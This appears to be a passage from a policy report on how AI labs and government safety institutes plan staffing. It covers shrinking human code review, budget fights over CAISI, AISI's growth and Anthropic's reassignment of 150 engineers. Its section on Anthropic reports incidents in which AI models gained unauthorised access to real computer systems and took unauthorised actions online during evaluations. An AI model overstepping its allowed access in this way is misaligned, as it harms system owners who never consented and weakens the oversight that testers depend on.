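At the company He and colleagues studied, code review quickly became the bottleneck. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which is reassuring, but that rate would not reflect many problems that take longer to appear.

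The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too. Public AI code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no visible sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

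*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026) collected developers' accounts of the extra load, in which reviewers get tired and then check less carefully or not at all. Developers also said that AI makes review faster and better, for example by explaining a change or pointing out which parts need attention. Review time per change may therefore also fall, though probably not as fast as the number of changes rises. One firm, StrongDM, has gone further and tells its agents that no human may review their code.

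A safety institute has less room to skimp on checking, because a wrong conclusion that a model is safe, or a test that nobody ran, may have no visible effect for a long time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that people are bad at judging. Automated research could then look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The paper does not measure this, but if it is right, checking such work could take at least half as long as doing it. In the illustrative example, checking that takes half as long as the work raises the human hours from 28 to 60.

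People also make most of the choices about what to work on. OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This may be changing. Anthropic asked its models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the test doesn't show that models have better judgement overall. It also covers only the choice of next step, which is much easier to judge than whether an investigation is worth doing.

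Computing power can limit output as well as use up the budget. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one processor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect harder failures to show up only when a model works for days, so that each test needs many long runs. A team with enough processors for one such experiment a week will still run one a week even if its code takes an hour to write instead of a month.

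Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has more experiments than it can run. In August 2026 it restricted work on its newest model, and the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for it. The median OpenAI researcher was also using more than $600 of AI models a day at public prices. Over 220 working days that comes to more than $132,000, which is over a third of the annual cost IFP assumes for a member of staff, although OpenAI presumably pays less than public prices for its own models.

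### The dispute over junior staff

People who expect fewer junior posts argue that agents are best at the work juniors usually start with, which is well-defined tasks that somebody else has planned, such as implementing a known method or running a set of experiments. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in July 2026 that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, which reported the remark, added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Brown works for the company that sells the model, but his remark fits what hiring managers told MATS in late 2025. Juniors also take up time that seniors could spend directing agents. In the earlier model, three juniors used 30% of a senior's week.

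The opposing position is that cheaper experiments create more work than they remove. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study of agents working on an open alignment problem, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers". If that is true across the field, the fourfold increase in tasks in the illustrative example is plausible. Checking could add more work. Safety research may also depend more on people than other AI research does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

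Both positions could be right. An institute might need more people in total but fewer juniors, if only experienced staff can do the extra checking. He and colleagues cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers. In their own data, AI raised output by similar amounts at most levels of seniority. However, they measured output by the number of changes written, which does not show how well developers judged those changes. Juniors can do some of the checking, such as comparing test transcripts with a list of known problems. Deciding whether an automated experiment supports its conclusion is harder, and people normally learn to do it by running experiments themselves.

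This learning is the strongest reason not to cut junior posts too quickly. In the earlier supervision model, an institute with three juniors for each senior went from ten seniors to about 62 in five years. If it instead decides that agents can do most junior work and keeps one junior for every two seniors, it ends up with between nine and ten seniors. A single employer can make up the shortfall by hiring seniors trained elsewhere, but the whole field can't. The loss would matter much less if AI systems could do senior work by then, but a plan that depends on this assumes that the fastest forecasts of AI progress are right.

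The evidence so far supports a modest version of the first position. AI companies with plenty of computing power and well-defined engineering tasks can probably already manage with fewer juniors per senior. A government institute whose main product is a judgement that other people rely on has less reason to reduce its share of juniors.

### Changing the estimate package by package

Because the gains differ so much between kinds of work, a single multiplier for the whole team is a poor way to include them. It is better to go through the bottom-up estimate and adjust each package. For the invented cyber team, which needed 7.5 person-years, suppose that AI tools halve the time needed to build tests and cut the time needed to run them by three quarters, but save nothing on reading transcripts or briefing officials:

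| Work package | Without AI tools | With AI tools, same tests | With AI tools, twice as many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the test tasks | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Run them on each new model | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Read transcripts and check scores | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Brief officials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total person-years | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

If the team runs the same tests, it needs 40% fewer people. If it doubles the number of tests because each one takes less work, it needs slightly more people than before, and reading transcripts takes up three eighths of its time instead of a fifth. The team leader should therefore ask how many tests ministers would use before deciding whether to hire, and should look for someone good at reading transcripts if they do.

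## How AI companies and government institutes decide staffing

AI companies and government institutes announce new teams, advertise jobs and publish some of their budgets, but they rarely explain how they decided how many people to hire. Outsiders can usually document what an organisation did but have to infer why.

### Headcount inside an AI company

At large technology companies, senior managers commonly decide how many posts each team may have for the coming year or half-year, and the team's leader recruits up to that limit or argues for a higher one. AI companies probably do something similar, but this is an inference from the rest of the industry, because they publish very little about how they divide posts between safety and other work. Even the size of their safety teams is uncertain. The two outside counts of OpenAI's safety staff are 15 and about 200.

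A company may advertise posts before it has settled the projects. When Anthropic introduced a new safety team in 2025, it named the team's planned research areas and asked for "pragmatic research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills". It also planned to run some projects through its own fellowship and MATS. In effect, it was seeking adaptable people for a broad area and planning to use fellows as extra capacity.

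A year later Anthropic was also recruiting by type of risk. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, reported in July that the company was hiring 32 safety and security specialists to prevent misuse of its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the number is weaker evidence than a company statement. If the summary is right, Anthropic decided that it would need experts in these subjects whatever its next model could do.

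Much of the work also falls to people outside the safety teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the company expects many of them to need large efforts across many departments. Its planners therefore have to forecast how much time other departments will give, which is harder than forecasting the safety team's own posts because those departments' managers have different priorities.

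### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

A company can also promise a share of its resources instead of a number of people. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The 20% applied to a fixed amount of computing power, so the pledge was smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would equal only 2% of the total by the end. The pledge also did not specify how much the team would get each year. A research leader needs to know that before hiring, because 30 people with enough processors for ten will spend much of their time waiting.

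OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share of computing power. Outsiders can't check how far short OpenAI fell without an account from the company of what the team used.

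The safest way to plan around a pledge of processors is to turn it into a schedule, such as a set number available from a given month, and to hire only as they arrive. Someone must also be in charge of the schedule, with the authority to enforce it when a product team wants the same processors.

### Thresholds that create work

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which list capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will put in place once a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cyber attacks needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

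In staff planning, a threshold can be treated as a project that may or may not happen and whose start date depends on a test result. Suppose the safeguards for one threshold take 60 person-months of work (an invented figure). If the company starts ten months before the release, it needs six people. If it waits until a test two months before the release shows that the model has crossed the threshold, it needs 30 people, or about 46 if each first spends three weeks learning the systems.

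Starting early seems well worth the cost in this example. If there is an even chance that the model won't reach the threshold, the company wastes 30 person-months on average, or about $875,000 at IFP's assumed cost of $350,000 a year per staff member. A company that expects $50M a month from the new model would lose more than $875,000 from a one-day delay.

Nobody knows exactly which safeguards to build until the tests show what the model can do. A company can start the predictable work early, such as tighter access controls, but other work, such as a filter that blocks requests for a particular kind of attack, may have to wait. It would then make sense to keep a few people on the predictable work all the time and to agree in advance which engineers the company will borrow for the rest. Companies also write the frameworks that set the thresholds and can change them, so a forecast based on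 a threshold can be wrong because the company moved it.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic made the clearest public transfer of staff in 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, revisits three incidents the company had reported on 30 July. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation. They could reach the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access.

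According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic responded to the incidents by temporarily reassigning 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It also planned to change its containment, monitoring and models, and to set new rules for outside testers.

This was a large move. The 150 engineers are nearly five times as many as the 32 specialists in the July recruitment, and equal to about 40% of the 373 safety staff in the columnist's rough count at four companies. At IFP's cost per government employee, they would cost about $52M a year, five times what Congress appropriated for CAISI, and engineers at an AI company probably cost more.

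We can only infer how Anthropic arrived at 150. When it announced the move, the company was still reviewing what had happened and planning an independent review with METR, so the number can't have come from a finished list of problems to fix. It seems more likely that managers judged how many suitable engineers product teams could spare. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it means other organisations shouldn't treat 150 as an estimate of how many people the work needs.

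The move also has drawbacks that the announcement leaves out. Some of the engineers' product work will be late, and those without a background in security have to learn from colleagues who are already busy with the incidents. But product engineers know the company's code, which takes a new recruit months to learn, so they may well be more useful than a security expert from elsewhere for tasks such as fixing permissions or improving logs.

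The word "secondment" suggests that they will go back. If they do, somebody will have to maintain what they built, so the next plan should include permanent posts for that work. A forecaster could learn a lot from how many of the 150 were still working on security a year later.

### Hosting outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators from independent organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. If the companies keep these promises, they and the evaluators will need staff for work that was not in their plans for the year.

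Suppose two companies each host eight evaluators and a home team of four supports them. That would take 20 experienced people, which is few compared with the whole field but many compared with the number who have run tests on unreleased models. Some would probably come from METR or AISI, whose own teams would then shrink.

The companies also need people to set up accounts, explain internal systems, answer questions and act on the findings. If each evaluator takes up a quarter of an employee's time, supporting eight evaluators takes two FTE. Fixing what they find could take far more work, and it is the hardest part to forecast, because companies invite outsiders to find problems that the companies don't know about.

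These promises are a weak basis for long-term hiring. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluation firm that hired eight permanent staff for one company would have to find other work for them if the company ended the evaluations. The firm could reduce this risk by asking for a contract with a minimum term, or by hiring people who could also test models for a government.

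Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that this leaves government evaluators with an unclear mission. If companies hire their own testers, a government institute might need fewer people to run routine tests and more to check the quality of those testers' work. Or it might need the same number as before, because private evaluators can't see classified information about threats.

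### AISI from 30 technical staff to over 100

The AI Security Institute has published enough progress reports to trace its growth, though not on a regular schedule:

| Date | What the institute reported |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Research team's capacity tripled since September |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers in the technical team |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

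From May 2024 to mid-2026 the institute's technical staff grew by roughly 75% a year, several times faster than McAleese's estimate for the whole field but slower than the institute's first months would have suggested. Between the end of October 2023 and early February 2024, 23 researchers joined, or about seven a month. At that pace, the institute would have had more than 200 technical staff by mid-2026. The comparison is rough, because the early figure ignores departures and the mid-2026 figure of "over 100" could mean 130, but early hiring rates seem a poor guide to later growth once the first wave of willing candidates has joined.

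Outdated staff numbers also remain online. A page on AISI's website still said "over 30 technical staff" above news items from February 2026. A planner who used AISI as a model and relied on that page would have started from less than a third of its real size.

The UK AI Safety Institute kept growing through its change of name and remit in February 2025. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised its turn towards defence and national security, pointing to a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Later that year, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as confirming that focus.

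The change probably disrupted staffing less than it might have, because the institute had first hired people whose work would be useful whichever risks ministers prioritised. Its January 2024 vacancies, listed by WiredGov, included a head of engineering, a frontend developer and a UX engineer (someone who designs how people use software) for its platform for testing models. The institute also invited people who were interested but unsure where they would fit to submit an expression of interest, which gave it a list of candidates before it had posts for them. No published figures show how many staff left because of the new remit, so this explanation is an inference.

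### Recruiting for criminal misuse

In July 2025, AISI was recruiting for its work on criminal misuse before it had fully defined that work. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*, the institute had divided the work into risk modelling, technical research and interventions, and was advertising for a workstream lead and for a research engineer to study how AI agents could help criminals. It had not decided what the interventions would be, but expected them to include a range of policy, technical and operational responses over time.

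The institute had settled part of the scope by the time it began hiring. The research engineer's job was recognisable because the institute already knew how to test what AI agents can do. The lead's job presumably included deciding what the rest of the team would do. If the institute had waited to hire until it knew which interventions to pursue, it would have had nobody to work that out.

With this order of hiring, a lead may design the programme around their own skills. A former police officer and a machine learning researcher would probably choose different interventions, and the institute would then hire to suit that choice. An institute can limit this risk by hiring for the interventions last, after risk modelling has shown which crimes AI makes much easier.

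A later advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), shows that the AI Security Institute (AISI) treats undefined work as normal. For this August 2026 vacancy, AISI wanted someone to turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan with clear deliverables. It warned that the person won't always have a settled roadmap, and the skills it listed included recommending that unsuccessful work stop. It also asked candidates which team they would prefer to join. This lets AISI fill posts in several teams through one recruitment round and decide late which team most needs a good candidate.

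The institute funds outside researchers to do some of its work, which means it doesn't have to hire staff for it. Its Alignment Project, which provides this funding, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, with total funding of £27M from AISI and its partners. The institute could not have hired enough people for these projects at the rate it was growing.

The October 2026 funding will test these methods again, because HM Treasury linked the extra £120M to testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, so AISI knows the topics but not the projects. The same package funds several other bodies that will want similar people, including the AI Biosecurity Lab, a £60M National Cyber Shield and a £70M centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities. An AISI hiring plan that doesn't account for them will probably be too optimistic about recruiting cyber specialists in particular.

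### CAISI's budget and the politics around it

CAISI shows how little an estimate of the work can matter when Congress sets the budget. Several figures for its yearly funding were in circulation during 2026:

| Yearly amount | Origin | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | Congress's appropriation for each of the financial years 2024 to 2026 | Still the centre's allocation, according to the Associated Press |
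| $15M | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | The loan period had ended |
| $20M | House bill to put the centre into law | The House science committee approved it in June |
| $27M | The president's request for 2027 | Congress had not agreed on a budget |
| $84M | IFP's estimate for the full list of tasks | Still a think tank's proposal |
| About $100M | Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | He had withdrawn his amendment |

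Only IFP's $84M figure comes from a published estimate of tasks. The president's request happens to be close to IFP's $26M figure for a limited centre. The appropriation had stayed at $10M for three years, while the models the centre tests changed greatly.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as putting the centre into law. Such a bill authorises spending, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately, so a law authorising $20M would not guarantee that the centre receives it.

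Accounts differ on why the bill stopped at $20M when its sponsor thought the centre needed five times as much. FedScoop reported that Obernolte withdrew his $100M amendment because of uncertainty about the need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that the House's spending ceiling stopped such amendments before lawmakers formally introduced them. Both could be partly true if Obernolte raised the amendment for discussion, knowing that the rules would block it. The difference matters to anyone preparing a staffing case, because better estimates might persuade a politician who is unsure of the need but wouldn't raise a spending ceiling.

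Other supporters asked for more money without naming an amount. In an April letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including IFP, asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre. The letter compared CAISI's $10M with the $55M that NIST had received for AI research and measurement as a whole. It is easy for 26 organisations to agree to ask for "more", but the centre's managers can't plan around a request with no amount.

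By late November the managers still didn't know their budget for the financial year that had begun on 1 October. *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on federal spending, reported that negotiations had stalled three weeks before temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, and that a government shutdown was possible. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre.

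Another loan from the Technology Modernization Fund looks unlikely to fill the gap. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), both chambers propose $5M of new money for the fund, half of what it lent CAISI. The fund can also lend money that agencies repay, but since 2025 its managers have given priority to full repayment, and a testing centre with no income would struggle to repay.

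Even a full budget is hard to spend well if it arrives late. If Congress approved the full $27M at the end of March, and the centre had spent $5M by then, it would have $22M for the remaining six months. If it spent all of that on hiring, it would have far more staff than $27M could support the following year. It would do better to fill the posts it is most sure it needs, spend the rest on contracts and computing power, and carry money over if the rules allow.

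### A centre without a permanent leader

The centre's staffing problems went beyond money. In April the White House removed the centre's new director four days after he started. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became the centre's acting director. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on one in The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

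The centre probably has fewer than 70 people, so losing three could matter. If the three were researchers who each supervised three juniors, nine juniors would need new supervisors. If they were managers, the centre would have fewer people to deal with AI companies and other agencies. The Associated Press also reported other departures but gave no number.

A centre in this position has trouble using any forecasting method. A bottom-up estimate needs someone with the authority to say which tasks matter, and an acting director who also runs the whole institute may not have time. Scenarios are easier to write, but the most important ones concern who will control the centre. A small group of senior people with security clearance would be enough if the White House wants quick private advice, whereas the centre will need many engineers and people who can write for the public if Congress makes it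 a public testing body with $100M.

The work is also growing. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers can miss a serious mistake by an AI agent unless they look at every step it took, and that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. This suggests that the centre, whose basic appropriation has not risen, needs people to read transcripts, as the hypothetical cyber team does.

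### The European AI Office

In May 2024, the European Commission announced plans for its new AI Office to have more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists (*Commission establishes AI Office*).

The figure is a poor guide to how many people do safety research there, because only one of the office's five units worked on safety. Others covered areas such as robotics, innovation and uses of AI for the public good. The office also enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, which is why it employs lawyers. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers, so copying the office's mix of staff would give them too many lawyers and too few engineers.

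The AI Act makes part of the office's work easier to forecast. It requires the providers of certain models to submit documents, and the resulting workload can be estimated from the number of providers. It is much harder to predict how many of them will break the rules and how hard they will fight in court. Comparing the 140 planned staff with the staff in post, by job type, would be one of the few direct checks of an official staffing plan in this field.

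### Speed, pay and the cost of being wrong

Companies can move existing staff faster than governments can hire new ones. Anthropic announced its transfer of 150 engineers a month after disclosing its incidents, while AISI took about two years to add some 70 technical staff. The comparison is partly unfair because the engineers already worked for Anthropic, but a government institute of 200 people doesn't have 150 product engineers to reassign. AISI's nearest equivalent is to recruit outside the usual rules, through what GovInsider calls "Class Approvals". Candidates for its programme manager post still go through an application, a work test and four interviews before the security check.

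Pay is less of a handicap in Britain than comparisons of civil service and company salaries usually suggest, because AISI adds a "technical allowance" to the civil service salary. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, almost as much as the basic salary. The top offer is about $193,000, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and AISI also contributes 28.97% of basic salary to a pension. AI companies can pay several times more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the US centre needed to attract people for "tours of duty", which implies that most of them will leave.

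At these salaries, AISI's best-paid employee costs about £167,000 including the pension contribution, before employment taxes and offices. Dividing AISI's budget by its headcount gives £200,000 to £300,000 per person, which must therefore include a good deal besides pay. An extra £40M a year might support more new people than those averages imply, provided spending on computing power and grants doesn't grow at the same rate.

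Governments disclose more than companies about money, but they could disclose more about their staff. AISI's planned budget, pay levels and interview stages are public, and the dispute over CAISI's funding can be followed in close detail. Neither body regularly publishes a breakdown of staff by job, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Companies disclose even less, and Anthropic's announcement of 150 seconded engineers is unusual in giving a number.

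Outsiders comparing the same two institutes may also get different answers. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The first probably compares £66M with $15M, and the second £60M with $10M. Both comparisons are fair, but they cover different years and treat the loan differently.

A wrong forecast harms a company and an institute in different ways. A company with too few security staff can delay a release or take engineers off its products, and its managers see the lost sales. The owners of the computer systems that Anthropic's models entered had no say in how many people Anthropic assigned to preventing this. An institute with too few testers may not notice until ministers need an answer that nobody has prepared. If it hires too many people and its budget then falls, the staff lose their jobs,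 and candidates will remember this when it next recruits.

A government's weak capacity can also harm AI companies. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI had tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its work seems to have had little influence on the decision. Companies benefit from a testing body that can give officials quick, credible answers, which may be one reason OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.
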